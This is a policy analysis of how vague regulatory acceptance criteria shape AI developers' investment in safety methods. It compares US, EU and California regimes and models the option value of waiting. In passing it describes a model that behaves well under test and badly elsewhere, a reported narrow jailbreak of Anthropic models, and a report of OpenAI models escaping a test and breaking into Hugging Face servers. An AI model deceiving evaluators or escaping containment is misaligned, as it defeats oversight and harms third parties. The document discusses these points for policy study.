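# How Uncertain Regulatory Acceptance Criteria Affect Investment in AI Safety Methods

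## What acceptance criteria are and how they can be uncertain

Firms that sell medicines, run nuclear plants or build aircraft must convince a regulator, with evidence, that what they do is safe enough. An acceptance criterion is the regulator's requirement for the kind and quality of that evidence and the result it must show. Some criteria are so exact that a firm can quickly check its own compliance. Others require only "adequate" safety, and the firm does not learn what counts as adequate until the regulator decides.

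Governments have begun to ask AI developers for safety evidence, but the techniques for producing it are still new. The companies that regulators oversee have much of the money and skill needed to improve those techniques. If they cannot tell what evidence a regulator will accept, they may not pay for anything better than what they already have. Whether vagueness has this effect, and whether detailed standards or broad principles would work better, depends on how firms respond to incentives. Most of the evidence on this comes from older regulated industries.

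### How evidence reaches a decision

A developer first picks an assurance method, meaning a technique for producing evidence that a system is safe, such as a capability test, an audit of a model's internals or a structured argument. It applies the method and submits a write-up of the results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps as a review followed by a decision, with a regulator sometimes doing both. The developer therefore pays for the method before it learns the decision. Acceptance uncertainty is the developer's doubt, when it decides whether to invest, about whether the regulator will accept the resulting evidence.

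Medicines approval is a mature version of the same process. *New rules?* (Davies and Smakman, 2024), an Ada Lovelace Institute comparison of British regulatory regimes, describes at least three phases of trials, from small safety studies in healthy volunteers to large studies in patients. Each trial compares people who take the drug with a control group on chosen measures, which for a cancer drug might be deaths, blood markers or tumour size. In general, a drug moves to the next phase only if it meets safety and efficacy thresholds set beforehand. The medicines regulator then decides whether the drug may go on sale, consulting a committee of medical experts on complex applications. A company can fail at any of these points, but its uncertainty is mostly about the drug, because it already knows that the regulator wants evidence from controlled trials.

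### A developer with a choice

Ashdown, an imaginary AI company, has no such assurance. It has trained a large model, expects to submit it to a regulator in about a year, and can afford one serious piece of safety work before then.

A developer could run tests that its staff know well, setting the model dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected network, and recording how often it succeeds. Regulators have seen reports of this sort before. Or the developer could create a new method that records the computations inside the model as it works and looks for patterns that accompany unsafe behaviour. This idea has some basis in current practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring internal computations among the ways to catch early signs of trouble.

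The new method appeals to Ashdown because a test shows only how the model behaves during the test. A model that behaved well when tested and badly elsewhere would pass the battery of tests, but an inspection might catch it. However, the work would take several researchers a year and produce tools with no other obvious use, so Ashdown would lose the money it spent if the regulator did not accept the evidence. Ashdown would also be a pioneer, the first firm to seek approval for a new kind of product or, as here, with a new kind of evidence. It might therefore prefer to wait. Economists use the term "option value of waiting" for what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until an uncertainty is resolved.

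### Five kinds of uncertainty

"Vague criteria" can refer to at least five kinds of uncertainty, and a regulator can resolve one without resolving the others.

Ashdown may not know which kinds of evidence count. The regulator might treat an inspection of the model's internals as proof, as a supplement to tests, or as interesting research. The same uncertainty applies to the familiar test battery. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on safety engineering to criticize developers who justify a release mainly by testing the finished model. They argue that aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a trial such as a simulated bird strike is one step among many. An official who shared that view would ask how Ashdown had designed and trained its model, and neither of Ashdown's two options would provide that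 information.

Even if the regulator accepts the battery, Ashdown still needs to know what result is enough. At least 12 AI companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, but Bengio and colleagues found that the field lacked clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk or for linking a model's capabilities to it. Thresholds were often implicit in a company's decisions, such as delaying a release, rather than based on measured evidence of harm. These were the companies' own thresholds, but a regulator setting a number would face the same difficulty. Setting one for the inspection method would be harder still, because there are no past results to compare against.

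It can also be unclear who will judge the evidence and how consistently. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) reports on a workshop of American officials and researchers. Participants said that regulators used to straightforward prescriptive rules were often uncomfortable exercising discretion, and some speculated that adjusting might take a generation. Firms worried that loose wording gave officials too much latitude in enforcement. Inconsistency can also help developers because, as Buhl and colleagues note, a subjective review will sometimes let an inadequate argument through. A firm that expects weak evidence to pass has less reason to invest in methods that produce strong evidence.

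The criteria may also change after the developer has committed its money. Climate policy offers some evidence on how much this matters to firms. Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026) found that firms which regard climate policy as credible are far more willing to invest, and that the difference was larger than the full effect of the carbon price. This finding concerns willingness to invest rather than actual spending, however, and Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies facing highly uncertain regulation did not necessarily postpone investment. Their motives for investing included competitive ones, such as securing resources, and relieving pressure from the institutions around them.

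Finally, there may be no criteria at all. In October 2024, Davies and Smakman found that most British sectors had few requirements or incentives for developers to make sure an AI system was safe or effective before use, though the European Union had legislated by then. Where no regulator asks for evidence, none can reject or reward Ashdown's. This situation calls for a duty to produce evidence. People often classify it as vagueness, but there is no wording to clarify.

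### From prescriptive standards to principles

Rules differ in how much they specify in advance. A prescriptive standard specifies the test to run or the result to reach. The strictest kind also specifies the means. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, gives the example of a rule that all new cars carry a specific type of catalytic converter, the device that makes exhaust less toxic. A performance standard sets a strict result but lets the firm choose the means. For example, it might cap exhaust pollution and let the carmaker use any converter or engine that meets the cap. A principles-based rule states only the aim, and the firm must choose and defend its method. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models, gives the example of "drive at a reasonable speed" in place of a limit of 70 miles per hour.

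Under a prescriptive rule, a firm knows in advance what it can and cannot do, according to research published by the UK government. But the types of rule overlap, and a rule's wording can matter more than its label. Coglianese and Nash compare two performance standards for vegetation beside a railway. One requires that it "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", and the other that it stay at least three feet from the track. The railway is free to cut, spray or pave under both standards, but it can confirm compliance by measuring only under the second.

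A numerical criterion does not always bring that kind of certainty. Participants at the same workshop agreed that performance standards work well when someone can measure the performance. For rare catastrophes, firms have to predict it with models, and if the regulator must approve the model, firms lose much of the freedom that performance standards promise. AI developers could easily face this problem. Buhl and colleagues sketch a criterion under which a system fails if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. This threshold is as exact as three feet, but at that rate one would expect a single such event in ten million years, so no period of testing could confirm it directly. Ashdown would have to argue from test scores or inspection results that its system meets the threshold, and the exact figure would not help it predict whether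 the regulator would accept the argument.

Qualification and safe harbours can also reduce acceptance uncertainty under any of these types of rule. Qualification is a regulator's advance decision that firms may rely on a method in any later application. It holds only for a context of use, meaning the specific purpose and conditions for which the regulator has accepted the method. For instance, a regulator might qualify Ashdown's inspection method only for detecting concealed abilities in text-only models. A safe harbour is a regulator's promise to treat a firm that follows a named practice as compliant, or to protect it from some liability.

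### Safety cases

In several industries, a firm that must defend its own choice of method writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Buhl and colleagues connect its later spread to a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics said that fixed design rules had not led developers to think through the safety of their systems as a whole.

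Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Ashdown's objective might be to show that its model poses no unacceptable risk. It could argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries, and offer the results of the battery as evidence. The scope would be the conditions under which the argument holds, perhaps for one year, with access only through a monitored online service and no substantial further training. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and Ashdown has to show otherwise. Ashdown could also include results from the inspection method to support a claim that the model did not hide its abilities during the tests.

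This openness to new evidence is much of the appeal of safety cases, but it also means that a requirement to submit one leaves most of the acceptance criteria unstated. The regulator has told Ashdown how to lay out its evidence, but Ashdown still has to guess what will persuade the regulator.

Some specialists think that supplying the missing criteria would defeat the purpose of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn AI safety arguments into hard standards. They argue that safety cases belong to a style of regulation that sets goals and lets each firm fit its argument to the context. They add that in established practice, the case starts when development starts and continues until the system is decommissioned. A case that a developer assembles afterwards risks becoming "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already taken. Even when firms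 do safety cases properly, it is hard to say how well they work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of their effectiveness, although practitioners mostly believe in them.

### Total spending and spending on new methods

If Ashdown doubled its safety budget and put all of it into a larger battery of tests, its total safety spending would double while its spending on new methods, such as inspection, stayed at zero. Much of the evidence about regulation and investment covers only one of these quantities. Uncertainty about acceptance criteria could easily move them in different directions, because a firm that withholds money from an unproven method may spend it on a proven one.

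In an example from outside AI, Frankfurt School (2026) compared German companies' capital spending before and after a ruling that damaged confidence in the government's commitment to the green transition. The green share fell from about 16% to 10.4%, while overall capital spending continued at moderate levels and the firms kept full access to credit. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but total spending alone would not have revealed most of the shift away from green investment.

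### Three positions

Some argue that vague criteria deter investment, because a firm that cannot predict the regulator's answer will stick to what has passed before or delay spending. The economist Kip Viscusi gave an early version of this argument in 1983, when he warned that capricious enforcement could lead firms to "forgo making improvements until after they are inspected and penalized" (quoted in Coglianese and Nash). Others argue that fixed criteria would do more harm, by freezing assurance methods at what the regulator knew when it wrote the rule, or by distorting them as firms learn to satisfy the test and neglect its aim. A third view is that clarity matters less than whether firms must produce evidence, what that evidence costs, and who is liable when a system causes harm.

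## What AI developers must show regulators in 2026

What Ashdown would have to show depends on where it releases its model. The US federal government runs a voluntary review on secret terms. The European Union has a binding law that leaves most of the detail to standards and codes. California requires developers to publish their own safety plans. None of the three has published a result that a general-purpose model must reach before release, but they differ a good deal in who can object to a model and on what grounds.

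### The American order and its classified test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave national security and Treasury officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

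Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development counts as covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other outside partner receives it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The benchmark measures what a model can do, and a high score brings the model into the review but does not fail it. The order contains no test for leaving the review, and it states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence. Even if Ashdown learned the classified threshold, it would know only whether the government wanted to see its model, not what officials had to find before they were content with a release. The order also does not mention any evidence that a developer might prepare itself. The government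 asks for access to the model, so neither Ashdown's inspection results nor a safety case would have an obvious place in the process.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that nobody outside government is equipped to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The Federation concedes that the proposal would add time and cost. It would also improve the test more than it would help developers predict the outcome, because the benchmark would stay classified.

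Developers might have learned something about what officials expect from the government's test reports. However, in *CAISI Letter*, Senator Budd (2026) asked about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests frontier models, had been told to stop publishing its findings.

### Two releases in June

Officials intervened in two releases before the framework was ready. On 12 June the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued for records about the government's AI reviews, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply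 and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped to attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic suspected that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and did not claim that its own were. It aimed to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or require a lot of resources to find, and to detect misuse through monitoring.

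The directive gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

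This account comes from Anthropic, which had to guess at part of the government's reasoning. If the account is right, the two sides were using different acceptance criteria. Anthropic had collected evidence that no universal jailbreak was known, but the government acted on a single narrow jailbreak. More testing for universal jailbreaks would not have settled the matter. The government's participation in pre-launch testing had not protected the company either.

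The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access the next day. Protect Democracy says that Mythos 5 had returned earlier for a limited set of trusted partners, whose names and selection criteria remain unpublished. The dispute centred on how severe a jailbreak is, and the models returned before there was an agreed criterion for judging this. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the industry had no shared standard and that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others were working on one.

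Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, argues that although no single step amounts to licensing, together they do, because a developer that has watched a rival lose its product will treat a request as an order.

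The Center is a critic of the administration, and it infers OpenAI's motive from the timing. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the argument holds even if everyone acted in good faith. A developer planning a release in July 2026 had seen officials hold back two leading companies' models within two weeks, though neither model had failed a published test.

### The framework that the government withheld

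A White House official confirmed that the AI framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with a wider group of companies on 4 August.

Much of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting, who are cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the same day. They said a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework has no clear definition of either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration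 would take part, and it is unclear whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public form. This is sensible for testing, since an early version may behave differently from the released one. But a developer like Ashdown then gets the government's first reaction only after paying for nearly all of its safety work.

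*SCOOP*, a Daily Signal report (Mitchell, 2026), contains differing accounts of the meeting. Some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance, while others attributed this to a framework that would change as the technology develops. Officials were already considering whether to extend the framework to open models. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody had a good understanding of what would put a model in the "penalty box".

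Companies outside the meeting had even less information. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the covered models, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, complained that a few large firms would know the standards and could act on them, while everyone else would have to guess.

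That probably overstates what the large firms know. A later report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, found that companies were essentially relying on memory, because officials had shown them the final document without letting them scan or photograph it. The companies still had questions about how to approach the government, who would review their models and which models counted. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling industry "you know what I mean". In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, still listed coverage and access to the framework as unsettled in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

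### Reasons for the secrecy, and the lawsuit

Mitchell's report gives two defences of the secrecy, which are national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The security argument makes sense for the benchmark, because a published test of hacking ability could show adversaries what the government can detect and what it is worried about. A commentary in Semafor adds that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. It also suggests that officials have no finished safety standard to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If that is right, publication would do little to reduce uncertainty about what regulators will accept.

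Many critics accept part of this. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to release the framework but grants that some portions might have to stay secret. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) agrees that frontier models need rigorous testing but objects to the undisclosed process for deciding which ones may go on sale.

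Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. It wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for granting access. It says it does not want the classified benchmark or the thresholds. Its complaint also bears on investment in safety methods. In July, OpenAI models had escaped an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy argues that developers and independent evaluators working on protections against a repeat cannot know whether the framework tests for such behaviour, or whether their protections match or conflict with what the government wants. The complaint names no company that dropped or changed a project for this reason, so it establishes the uncertainty but not its effect on investment.

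The government replied by letter on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter and its index, which list 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. In the letter, the government warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and also cites exemptions for commercial secrets and internal deliberation. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides.

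Among its grounds for withholding the framework itself, the government cites the exemption for classified information. This ground is weak because the order classifies only the benchmarking process, and when Axios asked about the framework in August, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A court may have to decide whether the framework is classified. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on this in early November.

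### European standards that arrived late

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include software that screens applicants for jobs or credit. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. After taking all precautions, they must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable, but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

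Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the Act's requirements. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference to it in the Union's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that meets the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may ignore the standard, but it must then persuade the authorities in some other way that its system complies.

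For some products, a missing standard also changes who assesses compliance. Providers of most high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, assess their own compliance. Providers of biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, may do so only if they apply harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, an outside body must certify the product.

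The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and originally wanted them finished by April 2025, but the first draft standard, on quality management, did not reach public consultation until October 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, so firms risked having to comply before they could see the standards.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until the standards and other guidance were ready, subject to final deadlines. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates. In May 2026 they agreed on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Under the Commission's plan, firms would not have known exactly when the duties would begin, but they would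 normally have had the standards first. Fixed dates let firms plan their budgets, but if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them.

### Providers that write their own criteria

Ashdown's model would come under the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't set a passing score for any of these duties.

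In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter requires each provider to write a framework that sets the provider's own criteria for accepting risk. For each systemic risk, the provider generally defines tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin and hold back a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

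Ashdown might define a tier as the ability to break into a well-protected company network without human help, and commit not to release a model at that tier without certain safeguards. It would test its model, compare the results with the tier and send a report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the European market. The AI Office could then question the tier, the tests or the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that the field lacked clear methods for setting thresholds like these, and the code requires providers to set their own and justify them.

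The code is more open about what counts as evidence than the American order. It gives examples of acceptable evaluation methods, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It also permits other methods and allows for the possibility that a provider may reach an equal or better result by different means. Ashdown could submit its inspection results and expect an official to read them, but it could not know how much weight they would carry.

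Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, but Meta declined and so must show compliance by other means. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

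Providers do not have to publish their full frameworks and model reports. The code calls only for summaries, and only where publishing them would help to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the AI Office accepts an unusual piece of evidence from one company, other developers may never hear of it, and they would then face much the same doubt as the first company did.

### California's duty to disclose

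California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies ways to check their claims. The law is partly meant to produce evidence for later policy, since legislating too early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

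A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, how it applies safeguards and when it brings in outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or national security.

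None of the numbers in the law is an acceptance criterion. The revenue and computing figures determine which companies it covers. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how likely such an incident must be before a developer has to hold back a release. The developer chooses its own threshold, and no official approves the model.

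California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own published framework. If Ashdown were large enough to be covered, it would therefore face little doubt about whether the state would accept its inspection method. But it would risk a penalty if it promised in its framework to inspect every model and the method then proved unreliable. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise only the familiar tests.

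Ziosi and her co-authors write that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. Its decisions will matter elsewhere too, because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would require developers to submit evidence to the department, but it doesn't set a score that a system must reach to pass.

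The Center for American Progress wants Congress to set clear requirements for frontier models. It also wants the president to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Court review would have given Anthropic a way to contest the June directive, and over time developers might learn from the judgments what evidence the government needs before it can block a release. They would learn less about what they must show to avoid being blocked. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

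### The regimes compared

The ratings below describe the uncertainty that a developer like Ashdown faces in December 2026 if its products fall under each regime.

| Regime | Which evidence counts | What result is enough | Who judges, and how consistently | Whether criteria may change | Whether there is a duty at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | High: officials test the model themselves with a classified benchmark | High: no published test for release | High: the NSA director decides coverage, and several officials review the model | High: the framework is still evolving, and the government has used export controls without warning | Medium: voluntary in law, under pressure in practice |
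| EU rules for high-risk systems | Medium: harmonised standards are unfinished | High: the Act requires "acceptable" risk without defining it | Medium: most listed systems need only self-assessment, with national authorities checking later | Medium: legislators have already moved the dates once | Low: binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Medium: the code gives examples of methods and allows others | High: the provider sets the criteria, and the AI Office may dispute them | Medium: one office, with enforcement powers only since August 2026 | Medium: a harmonised standard could replace the code | Low: binding since August 2025 |
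| California's SB 53 | Low: the law lists what to publish, and the developer chooses its methods | None to meet: the developer sets its own threshold | Low: no approval, but the attorney general can act on broken commitments | Medium: the state is still working out the details | Low for disclosure, but no duty to prove safety to an official |

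## The case that vague criteria deter investment

The argument that vague criteria deter investment can hold even if developers care about safety. Ashdown might believe that its inspection method works but still do best to spend the money elsewhere or keep it while it is unclear whether the regulator will accept the method.

Economists have argued for decades that uncertainty deters investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, concluded that governments may encourage investment more through stability and credibility than through tax incentives or interest rates. In AI policy, the most direct statement comes from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body. Its *Industry temperature check* (2022) reported "considerable hesitancy to invest resources" in assurance techniques that might prove irrelevant to or incompatible with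 future rules.

Firms might hesitate because they are waiting for the criteria, prefer methods that regulators already accept, or want a rival to go first.

### Waiting for the criteria

The theory of waiting owes much to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1983), which tried to explain why business investment swings so sharply. The paper assumes that firms cannot undo an investment and that useful information keeps arriving, so a firm can hold its money for a year and see what it learns. Bernanke's 1980 working paper states that a firm should invest only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that next year's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

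He illustrated the rule with an economy that imports energy, just after its suppliers have formed a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Either kind is certain to earn more than idle money, which earns nothing. Yet for a time they may build neither, because the better choice depends on whether the cartel lasts. Once it has lasted long enough to look permanent, they invest heavily in energy-saving machines. Dixit and Pindyck later developed the idea into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book.

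The same reasoning applies to Ashdown. Suppose its inspection method costs $10 million and is worth $25 million if the regulator accepts it and nothing otherwise. The chance of acceptance is 50%, and Ashdown discounts future money at 10% a year. If it invests now, its expected profit is 0.5 × $25 million − $10 million = $2.5 million, so investing looks worthwhile on a simple calculation.

But suppose the regulator will publish its criteria in a year. Ashdown can wait and spend the 10 only if the criteria allow its method. It then has a 50% chance of gaining 15 a year later, which is worth 0.5 × 15 ÷ 1.1, or about 6.8, today. Bernanke's rule explains the difference. Waiting reduces the present value of Ashdown's expected gain by about 0.7, but saves it an expected 5 by removing a 50% chance of losing 10.

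| Chance of acceptance | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −2.5 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 88% | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 95% | 13.8 | 13.0 |

Ashdown invests now only if the chance of acceptance is above about 88%, although 40% would be enough if it had to decide today or never. A larger reward does little to change this. At a 50% chance of acceptance, the method would have to be worth more than 120, twelve times its cost, for Ashdown to invest now.

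The example exaggerates the effect, because a single announcement resolves all the uncertainty and delay costs so little. But the effect can also be large in more realistic models. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) modelled projects whose costs and benefits fluctuate continuously, and found that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

Bernanke noted that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest or wait if it is unlikely to shrink soon. If Ashdown expected the regulator never to publish criteria, it would gain nothing by waiting and would invest now for the expected 2.5. A regulator that promises criteria next year can therefore delay an investment that would have been made immediately if no criteria were expected.

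How long Ashdown would wait for criteria depends on its discount rate. At 10%, it would wait even if they were eleven years away, which is hard to believe in AI because a method built for today's models may be of little use on the models of 2029. If Ashdown used a rate of 50% to allow for this, it would wait only for criteria due within about two years and eight months, and otherwise build at once.

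This suggests that a series of short delays could do more harm than one long delay announced at the start. A firm waiting for the EU's late harmonised standards would have had a reason to keep waiting at almost every stage.

However, permanent silence would be worse than waiting for criteria when a method has a low chance of acceptance. With a 30% chance of acceptance, Ashdown would never build its tools if the regulator stayed silent, but if criteria were coming, it would have a 30% chance of building them a year later. With a 50% chance, Ashdown would build straight away if the regulator stayed silent, but half the time the regulator would refuse its method.

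### Whether AI firms do wait

CDEI asked people in three British sectors to name their most pressing barriers to AI assurance. Regulatory uncertainty was a high-priority barrier in finance and a low-priority one in connected and automated vehicles. It did not appear in recruitment, where the sample was smaller. Lack of knowledge and skills was a high priority in all three sectors. These answers date from 2022, before the EU had passed its AI Act. They also concern the adoption of assurance techniques in general, so they do not necessarily show what keeps firms from developing new ones.

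Later British research found plenty of confusion about regulation but offered less evidence of firms waiting for clarity. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the government's technology department, DSIT, drew on a survey of 1,347 business leaders. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulations. DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies*, which presents the survey, lists not understanding the British regulatory approach (52%) as the most common reason, just ahead of limited understanding of assurance techniques (50%). Some of these respondents may not have known the rules because they had not read them, and clearer rules would not help their firms.

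The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) acknowledged that technical standards were still developing, so it was unclear what standards AI systems and the firms that assess them should meet. Imperial College London researchers listed unclear regulatory guidance, skills gaps and a lack of long-term funding among the limits on the supply of AI assurance in defence and security. Neither source separates the effect of unclear criteria from that of the other obstacles.

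Some evidence points the other way. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, found that staff often use the prospect of regulation to win budgets for responsible AI work. They cited both existing rules and forthcoming ones, such as the EU's. In the CDEI report that recorded their hesitancy, participants also described future regulation as a key driver of assurance.

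These findings are compatible if firms respond separately to the duty to provide evidence and to the criteria for judging it. A firm that expects to have to give a regulator some kind of evidence has a reason to hire staff, keep records and run tests, and if the rule is vague it may do more than the rule requires. It has much less reason to pay for a specialised method that the final criteria might exclude. The studies in the review mostly concern general support for responsible AI, so they are evidence against the idea that firms stop spending while they wait for the final criteria, but they provide little evidence about spending on new methods.

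### Choosing what the regulator already accepts

A developer that cannot wait may turn to a familiar method. Suppose Ashdown's test battery also costs 10 and the regulator is certain to accept it. Its evidence is weaker and would support only a limited release, so it is worth 18 rather than 25. Ashdown gains 8 from the battery, compared with 2.5 from building the inspection tools now and 6.8 from waiting. The inspection method would need a better than 72% chance of acceptance to be the better investment.

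This preference lasts as long as the doubt does, regardless of when or whether the regulator publishes criteria. It leaves total safety spending unchanged, since Ashdown spends 10 either way. It could also reinforce itself, because each battery that developers submit gives officials more practice in reading test results and more past scores to compare them with, while inspection remains unfamiliar.

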